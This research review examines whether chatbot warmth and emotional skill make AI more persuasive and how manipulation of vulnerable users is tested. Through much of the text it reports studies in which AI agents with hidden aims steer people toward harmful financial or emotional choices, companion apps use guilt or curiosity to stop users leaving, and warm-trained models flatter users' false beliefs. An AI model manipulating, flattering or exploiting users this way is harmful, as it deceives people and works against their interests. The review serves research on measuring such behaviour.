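Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to trust the chatbot when sources conflict. They emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large (odds ratio 1.9, p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more whether it is right or wrong. The evidence for this is also fairly weak, since the effect across all answers was smaller and not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.6, p = 0.077). Warmth did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because some people who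 accepted the chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the StormShield experiment. Participants in this study saw the chatbot's suggestion before they gave any answer, so the study measured whether they accepted information, not whether they changed an opinion. People could be more willing to accept a suggestion from a warm chatbot without finding its arguments more convincing.

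### Optimistic and pessimistic fundraisers

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested a wider range of manners. They had 360 people in the UK and the European Union talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight personalities. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would donate.

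Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Emotional chatbots raised about as much as rational ones, and authoritative ones about as much as submissive ones. The researchers had expected optimistic chatbots to raise more, but the pessimistic ones raised slightly more (p = 0.05). Optimism or pessimism accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations, and the difference may be due to chance because it was one of several comparisons.

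The chatbots also differed in what they said. Rational ones were prompted to use statistics and emotional ones to tell personal stories. Pessimistic ones had to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope. The chatbots could also make up realistic data and stories. Any difference in donations could therefore have come from what the chatbots said.

In a separate check, Genç and colleagues asked 193 people to identify the chatbots' personalities. Participants recognised optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, but emotional or rational reasoning only 74% of the time. When a chatbot was both pessimistic and rational, fewer than half recognised it as rational. The comparison between emotional and rational chatbots is weaker because many people may not have perceived the difference.

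### Empathetic phrases and conspiracy beliefs

Wang and Tanes-Ehle (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science*, came closer to varying only empathy. In June 2021, they recruited 189 people who believed, or were unsure about, one of two conspiracy theories, either that someone had engineered the Covid-19 virus and released it on purpose or that climate scientists manipulate their data for money and prestige. Participants either read a corrective article or talked to a scripted chatbot that gave equivalent information. One version of the chatbot also acknowledged that the science could be confusing and that many people felt the same way.

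| Topic | Article | More empathetic chatbot | Less empathetic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Climate change | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The table shows the average fall in belief on a 7-point scale. The more empathetic chatbot reduced belief slightly more than the other on both topics, but neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the topics gives it an advantage of roughly 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. With only 30 to 38 people in each chatbot group, the experiment couldn't distinguish a small benefit from none.

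The empathetic phrases also didn't make the chatbot seem significantly more likeable or credible. Wang and Tanes-Ehle acknowledge that the empathy in their scripts may have been too weak. On climate change, the more empathetic chatbot outperformed the article among people who were comfortable with ambiguity. But this comparison is between a conversation and an article, so it doesn't show that empathy was responsible.

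Models often add empathetic phrases without being asked. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies contained an expression of trust, such as the phrase in the paper's title. These expressions were much rarer in human comments that had changed someone's mind. Readers predicted that the AI replies were more likely to succeed in 83% of comparisons, but nobody measured whether the replies changed any opinions.

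### Trust as an intermediate step

A warm chatbot may be more persuasive because people trust it more and so are more willing to believe it. *The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse. This explanation requires both that warmth raises trust and that trust makes people easier to persuade. Researchers then call trust a mediator, and they estimate its contribution, the indirect effect, by multiplying the effect of warmth on trust by the effect of trust on persuasion.

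In the StormShield experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on trust in the assistant. Yazan and colleagues measured two kinds of trust on 7-point scales. "Emotional trust" meant feeling secure and comfortable about relying on the assistant, and "competent trust" meant considering it honest and unbiased. On average, warmth changed emotional trust by 0.03 points and competent trust by −0.07.

Each extra point of competent trust went with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, and each point of emotional trust with a 2.9-point smaller one. The indirect effect of warmth was therefore:

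(−0.07 × 3.5) + (0.03 × −2.9) ≈ −0.3 points

This is tiny on a 100-point scale. The two trust effects also ran in opposite directions, which is hard to interpret because the two kinds of trust were closely correlated (about 0.77). A statistical model can have trouble separating the effects of measures that overlap this much.

In the donation experiment, pessimistic chatbots did lower people's trust in them, by 0.22 points, and their perceived competence, by 0.37. Each additional point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of competence with €0.92 more. Multiplying these figures suggests that pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person, but they raised slightly more. Either something else about them more than made up for the lost trust, or trust did not cause people to give more.

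Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language may put people in a negative mood that makes them comply. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because although pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood, people in a better mood gave more.

In both experiments, the researchers measured trust after participants had made their decisions. Someone who has just agreed to donate may conclude that the chatbot was trustworthy, just as donors to Save the Children may have rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers partly because they had donated. To test whether trust makes people easier to persuade, researchers would need to change trust directly, for example by telling a random half of participants about an assistant's good record, and then compare how easily the two halves were persuaded.

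### Warm training and accuracy

The experiments with reworded answers kept the information constant, but training a model to be warm may also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the loss of reliability was especially pronounced when users expressed vulnerability. They published the results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

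The warm models were also more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. They were 40% more likely to validate a user's false belief (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). For example, most models say that coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, 2026).

In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the cause of the decline in accuracy. They argue that retraining a model on long, casual chats may make it worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats. The original study had used 1,617 ChatGPT conversations with the replies rewritten to be warm. The reply used 15,870 conversations of the same kind to retrain three small models, once with the replies unchanged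 and once with warm rewrites.

| Model and test | Original model | Retrained on unchanged replies | Retrained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B, factual recall | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B, truthfulness | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, factual recall | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, truthfulness | 73% | 70% | 71% |

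Retraining on the unchanged replies made all three models worse on both tests. On the four tests used in both the original study and the reply to it, the warm models scored about 2 percentage points higher on average than the models retrained on unchanged replies. This is good evidence that retraining can reduce accuracy without added warmth.

It doesn't show that warmth is harmless, though, and some of the reply's other results suggest that it isn't. Shi and colleagues also made GPT-4o-mini warmer by changing only its instructions, and its factual recall fell from 73% to 62%, a drop that retraining can't explain. When they retrained the three small models on data closer to the tests, the uniformly warm version of each became less honest. In a preliminary experiment, rewarding one model for empathy also weakened its factual recall and honesty.

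The reply is particularly weak evidence about sycophancy. On its test, the three original models already gave sycophantic answers 94% to 96% of the time, so warm training had almost no room to make them worse. The harm from warmth seems to depend on the model, the task and how the developer adds it. The reply's title overstates its results.

Neither side measured persuasion, but a model that agrees with users' false beliefs will be poor at correcting them, and one that makes more mistakes will give users more false information. The verification experiment suggests that users may be more likely to accept those mistakes from a warm chatbot and no more likely to check them. But that experiment kept the answers the same, so the combined effect of warmer wording and lower accuracy remains untested.

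### Surface warmth and emotional skill

The StormShield and verification experiments tested surface warmth, because the praise and emojis did not depend on what a participant felt. The retraining comparisons did too, because they applied a warm style to every conversation. The conspiracy experiment used more empathetic wording, but the chatbot was scripted to say it understood a confusion that some participants might not have felt. The donation experiment varied personality and content, and also didn't test how well a chatbot recognised anyone's feelings.

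Some of the reply's other tests come closer to testing emotional skill. In one, Shi and colleagues trained models to be warm in emotional support but direct in mathematics. Knowing when to be warm is part of emotional skill, but here the tone depended on the source of the question, not on a judgement about the user. In another, they added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to factual questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering them. Such replies were inappropriate, however kindly worded, but the test did not measure whether they made the model less persuasive.

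## How AI exploitation of emotional vulnerability is tested

In an invented example, a man whose closest friends have moved away asks a chatbot whether to keep paying £15 a month for its premium version. One chatbot might list the features he uses most. Another might remind him how quiet his evenings used to be and say it would hate to lose him. If he keeps paying in both cases, the two chatbots score the same on a persuasion test. A manipulation test also has to examine how each chatbot got him to stay and whether staying was bad for him.

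### Process, outcome and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason about a decision, and it occurs even if the attempt at manipulation fails. Outcome harm is a resulting change in the person's beliefs or behaviour that goes against their interests. The researchers measure the process through propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative cues such as guilt or false urgency. They measure outcomes through efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group.

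Neither measure shows whether a change was bad for the person, so researchers also have to decide what would have been good for them. Some design one option to be the best, while others rely on what the user has said they want.

### Financial and emotional decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions and to one of three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each person worked through three hypothetical situations for which the researchers had chosen the right answers in advance. The financial situations involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

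Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and had unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but recurring fees. In the emotional situations, the good option was to take practical steps and seek support, and the harmful ones were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

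Participants rated all four options, exchanged at least ten messages with an agent, and then rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

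| Agent | Financial: harmful shift | Financial: shift to best option | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: shift to best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the gap is large in both. A "harmful shift" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so some of these people ended up no worse off than they started. The study also had no group without an AI, so the gap combines the harm done by the manipulative agents with the benefit of the neutral agent's advice.

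Giving the agent a list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people made harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause these shifts, which goes a little too far. Both manipulative agents were also told to consider the person's emotions and personality weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent with only a hidden objective would have done.

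The agent with the list rarely used guilt or urgency. In emotional situations, 45.8% of its replies used "pleasure induction", which aims to create good feelings, and only 5.1% used guilt. Urgency appeared in 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of those about emotions. A test for only pressure and threats would have missed most of this agent's behaviour.

Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In open comments about financial decisions, 13.2% of those who talked to the manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those whose agent had the list of tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. These rates are low, as they were for the hidden promotion in the bookshop, but nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, so more may have noticed. Noticing may not be enough to protect someone, so *AI Watchdog* (2026)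 measures whether people recognise a suspicious message separately from how often they choose the option the AI is steering them towards.

### Policy, finance and health in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In the policy task, participants rated their support for a national policy. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

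Gemini then argued for one side over at least five exchanges. With explicit steering, it was told to use manipulative cues. With non-explicit steering, it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK), invest an extra £1, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants thought the stakes were real.

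The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers people who initially disagreed with the AI or the cards. "Strengthened view" covers those who already agreed or were neutral, and counts anyone who moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
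| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
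| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. In policy, it changed views and gained signatures, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, explicit steering made people more likely to switch sides, but neither explicit nor non-explicit steering detectably changed their behavior. Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

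People may not be harder to manipulate about health, though. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others. The finance result also needs care, because participants invested their bonus in whatever strategy they had settled on, and some may have invested because discussing the funds made them more confident in their own plan.

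Results in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and US found no difference. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. The petition experiments also found a mismatch between attitudes and actions.

The study doesn't establish that anyone chose badly. Neither fund is wrong for everyone, and a participant who moved to the stable fund after hearing a fair argument counts the same as one who was frightened into it. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." Their evidence of manipulation comes from the transcripts.

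### More manipulative cues, similar results

An AI judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, pressure to conform, and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions had nearly the same effect on policy views, signatures and donations, so how often a model used these cues was a poor predictor of how much it influenced people.

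Associations with the outcomes also varied by cue. People were less likely to adopt the AI's position, or act on it, when the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the AI blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The AI may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. An experiment that randomly varied the amount of each cue would be more informative. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) comes closer to this. In that study, 120 people each received twelve tasks, with neutral messages and several kinds of manipulation, including emotional urgency, at different levels of intensity.

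The counts are also uncertain, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. Counting cues also doesn't show whether the AI exploited a particular person's vulnerability. A warning about hospital waiting lists gets the same label whether the listener is a healthy student or someone whose father has just died waiting for an operation.

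### When users say goodbye to a companion

AI companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The goodbye provides a simple standard for harm because the user has just said they want to leave.

To measure how often chatbot apps exploit users' emotions when they say goodbye, researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, each after four exchanges of messages. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two of the researchers checked the replies for tactics such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, implying that the chatbot would suffer, or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

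PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59.0% of its replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it gives 31.2%. In three sets of chat records, people said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would encounter these replies most often.

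To measure how well different replies kept people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

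| Chatbot's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

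All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The difference was a few messages and, at most, about 80 seconds. The abstract says the replies raised engagement "by up to 14×", but that ratio is large mainly because the control group sent almost no messages.

The comparison is also biased in favour of the manipulative replies, because the neutral reply ended the conversation while most of the others invited an answer. A harmless question such as "See you tomorrow?" would also have invited one. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. For example, when the chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

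The most effective reply relied on curiosity and was the least emotional. It drove nobody away from the app, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea that the chatbot existed only for the user added the least time and was among the replies most likely to drive people away. The extra engagement was linked to participants' self-reported curiosity and anger, not to guilt or enjoyment.

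This is weak evidence that guilt is harmless in companion apps, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A third experiment found that the curiosity reply worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, but neither compares to months of nightly conversations. Someone who has confided in the same companion since a divorce may find it much harder to ignore a plea not to leave.

### Predicting belief change from a transcript

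*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could estimate from a transcript how much a person's beliefs had changed. If it could, developers could look for harmful influence without running an experiment each time. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person depend on it. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the person, or no hidden aim.

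Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. The odds of moving towards the belief that served the harmful aim were about twice as high when the AI had that aim. But the belief that AI can provide emotional support is not clearly harmful or mistaken. Shen and colleagues also revealed the hidden aim afterwards and asked participants how wrong it was, so the people affected could at least judge it themselves.

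The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Nearly all of the scores correlated with the size of the belief change at between −0.05 and 0.04. The highest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. These methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, but they didn't identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most.

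Four AI models that predicted each person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. The models were also given the starting rating, which probably helped because of regression to the mean. The best model's typical error was still 20 points, compared with roughly 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Adding personality scores and other personal details did little to improve most models' predictions, so these details are not yet a useful way to tell who is susceptible.

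### Simulated victims

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on only simulated users, in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, shopping, life plans, civic issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. GPT-4o plays a user with a specified personality and weaknesses, and the tested model replies for four turns while following a given objective. Another copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and the tested model's private reasoning, then scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

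Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had instructions to be objective and respect the user's independence, its score fell by 1.0 point for emotional blackmail and 1.4 for encouraging dependency. Such comparisons are an easy way to see how instructions change a model's behaviour.

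CogManip is much less useful for measuring how well manipulation works. Yue and colleagues rated how well the simulated users resisted, and resistance fell as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages). Emotional blackmail had the strongest link to lower resistance of any strategy. But among real people, guilt was associated with less change in the DeepMind study, and the needy farewell was the least effective of the five. A language model playing a lonely person may be imitating lonely characters in stories when it gives in to emotional blackmail.

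Simulated users may also affect how often a model manipulates. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. Researchers therefore need to check even propensity scores against some conversations with real people.

### Deceiving people in order to protect them

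Researchers can't tell participants beforehand about the AI's hidden aim without spoiling the test, so participants consent without knowing an important fact. Ethics boards oversaw the experiments with real people, and the researchers added safeguards. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and explained the best options afterwards. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and revealed the AI's aim at the end. Akbulut and colleagues made participants watch a video about the deception and pass a quiz on it.

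Even mild experiments can upset people. One participant in the farewell study later wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's reply reminded them of a former partner who had threatened suicide. Yue and colleagues used simulated users to avoid this risk, but tests on simulated users can't show how a real person would be affected.

The safeguards also limit what researchers can learn. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities only when this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm on purpose, so they have to infer it from small losses and brief changes of mind.

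Publishing the methods also carries a risk, because someone could copy the manipulative prompts. Sabour and colleagues released theirs anyway, partly because the agent without a list of tactics had manipulated people just as well as the agent with one.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The people most at risk are often missing from these experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a current physical or mental illness, and Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups, companionship and mental health to future work. Excluding ill people protects them, but the results may then understate the danger to them.

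It is also unclear how to identify vulnerable people. Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that made participants easier to manipulate. Participants with lower self-esteem tended to make worse financial decisions (p = 0.03), while the links with unemployment and trust in AI were weaker and could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers tested many traits, even the self-esteem result needs replication.

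Vulnerability may depend less on lasting traits than on circumstances. Shen and colleagues treat vulnerability as one of several conditions that make manipulation worse, along with how hard the resulting action is to undo and how much more power one side has. A confident person can be vulnerable for a week after a bereavement, or only when one subject comes up. The expectant mother shopping for a car seat would probably have passed any health screening, but she revealed her fear to the chatbot by mentioning that she read accident reports at night.

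## Whether emotional skill scores predict persuasive effect

No published study appears to have measured emotional skill and persuasive effect on the same AI models. Researchers who build emotional skill tests don't check whether the models change anyone's mind, and persuasion experiments don't usually test the chatbot's emotional skill. The existing evidence comes from studies of a related skill and from separate rankings of emotional skill and persuasiveness, which cover mostly different models.

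Theory of mind is the related skill of working out what someone else knows and wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3 in a game about three policy proposals. The listener lacked some of the facts. Two particular facts would win the listener over to the persuader's proposal, but all the facts together would favour a different one. The persuader therefore had to find out what the listener knew and cared about before deciding what to reveal.

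When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 won 6% of games, no better than chance, and human persuaders won 29%. Against human listeners who played a role with assigned values, o3 won 51% and human persuaders won 34%. When listeners judged by their own values, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Neither of o3's leads was statistically significant, but o3 clearly didn't need the skill it had failed to show with the program in order to persuade human listeners. It asked them very few questions and revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did.

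Understanding the listener might still have helped o3 persuade people. When Moore and colleagues showed it what listeners knew and valued, its success rate with people judging by their own values rose from 43% to 94%. That comparison used only 41 games, and the rise was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Knowing what someone values is also different from recognising what they feel, and a study of one AI model can't measure the correlation between emotional skill and persuasion across models.

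### Lining up separate rankings

The emotional skill leaderboard AttuneBench and a persuasion experiment both ranked a Claude model first and Grok 4 last, but this match alone doesn't show that emotional skill scores predict persuasive effect. In the experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), four models argued against people's views on immigration or the minimum wage. Compared with a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who ended up on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues.

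However, Grok 4 is the only model on both lists, and the other matches are between different models from the same company. Even with four matched models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The order of persuasive effect also changes with the task. In the conspiracy experiments, Grok 4 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did.

A model's persuasive effect can also change with its instructions. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models when Chen, Kalla and Le simply told it to persuade (20.4 points), and the least persuasive when they told it to use information (11.0 points). A single emotional skill score for GPT-5 couldn't predict both results.

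In some settings, persuaders may differ too little for any score to predict much. The bookshop experiment found no significant differences between models, though it was too small to rule them out. Human persuaders within the same group, such as elite debaters, also seem to differ little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of true effects within a group was typically about 0.7 percentage points. If emotional skill correlated at 0.5 with persuasiveness in such a group, someone one standard deviation above average in skill would move listeners only about 0.35 points further than average.

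### General ability as a shared cause

A generally capable model may score well on tests of both emotional skill and persuasion even if its emotional skill doesn't make it more persuasive. AI benchmarks tend to rank models similarly even when they are meant to measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

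General ability also seems to correlate with persuasiveness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation in conversations with people on controversial topics. The more persuasive models also drew more positive emotional reactions. This could reflect emotional skill, or people may simply feel better about a conversation that has convinced them.

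Suppose emotional skill scores have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, and persuasive effects have one of 0.7. Even with no other link between them, skill and persuasion would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers can adjust for general ability by calculating a partial correlation:

partial r = (r<sub>SP</sub> − r<sub>SG</sub> × r<sub>PG</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>SG</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>PG</sub>²)]

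Here S is emotional skill, P is persuasive effect and G is general ability. If the observed correlation between S and P were 0.60, the correlation adjusted for G would be (0.60 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09.

Adjusting for general ability works only if the skill score also measures something else. Scores on the original EQ-Bench had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on a general knowledge exam, so the exam scores left only about 6% of the variation unexplained. Paech regarded that correlation as a strength, because the test was partly meant as a quick measure of broad intelligence. Newer tests such as AttuneBench, which separates several skills, should be more useful for this adjustment.

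Comparing models of similar age would also help because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. But similar models have similar scores, which makes noise a bigger problem.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Reliability is the share of the differences between models' scores that is real, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

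observed r = true r × √(reliability of skill score × reliability of persuasive effect)

Reliability depends on how much the compared models' scores differ, as well as on the test. Paech found that repeated runs of EQ-Bench varied by 2.9% on average, or about 1.5 points for a model that scores 50. This hardly mattered in 2023, when models' scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, a quarter of the variance would be noise (1.5² / 3²), and reliability would be 0.75.

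Persuasive effects are noisy even in large experiments. On the minimum wage, the four models tested by Chen, Kalla and Le had effects of 16.7, 14.5, 13.6 and 10.7 points, each with a standard error of 1.4. The variance of these four numbers is about 6.2, and sampling error accounts for about 2.0 of it, so the reliability is roughly 0.68, though this estimate is based on only four models.

With these two reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.68), or about 0.36. Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the true correlation, but doing so also magnifies the uncertainty.

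The formula can't correct for a test that reliably measures the wrong thing. EQ-Bench scores correlated only weakly with SECEU scores, although both tests involve rating the strength of four emotions. They can't both be very good measures of the same skill, so a study could find a link with persuasion using one test and miss it using the other.

### How many models a correlation needs

With 11 models, as in AttuneBench, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would detect it only about a third of the time. Any significant estimate would then overstate the correlation, because it would have to be above 0.60.

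The number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation is approximately:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

For a correlation of 0.5, arctanh(r) is 0.549 and n is 29. If noise reduces the correlation to 0.36, n rises to about 59.

These figures hold only if each model is an independent case. But four of AttuneBench's 11 models come from Anthropic, and models from one company share data and training methods. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main pattern remaining in benchmark scores after accounting for general ability is "Claudiness", which is associated with Claude models. If Claude models happened to be both emotionally skilled and persuasive for unrelated reasons, including several of them would make the link between the two look better supported than it is. Adding older and weaker models would increase the number of cases but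 also make general ability a bigger confounder.

Comparing conversations instead of models gives far more data. Chen, Kalla and Le had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, including validating the user's concerns or feelings. Attitudes changed less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted the user more. But even a sample this large can't show whether rebuttal reduced the change, because a chatbot may argue more with people who are already resisting, just as it may sound more understanding with people who are starting to agree.

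### Changing one model's emotional skill

A better test would change the emotional skill of a single model and see whether its persuasive effect changes too. For example, a chatbot might encourage people over 60 to book a free hearing test. A retired teacher asks how visible hearing aids are, then mentions that his father wore one and everyone shouted at him. A less skilled version would only describe the size of modern hearing aids. A more skilled version would give the same description but also acknowledge his fear of being treated as old.

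Researchers could create the two versions by prompting or training the model differently. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by having it talk to simulated users and rewarding it according to how they felt at the end. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and it kept most of its mathematics and coding ability. Since retraining alone can reduce accuracy, the less skilled version should go through similar training without the emotional reward.

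The versions must then give the same facts at the same length and speed. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made an AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Both hearing-test chatbots could use the same list of checked facts, the same word limit and the same fixed delay. Acknowledging the teacher's fear takes a sentence, so the other version would need a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps restating his question.

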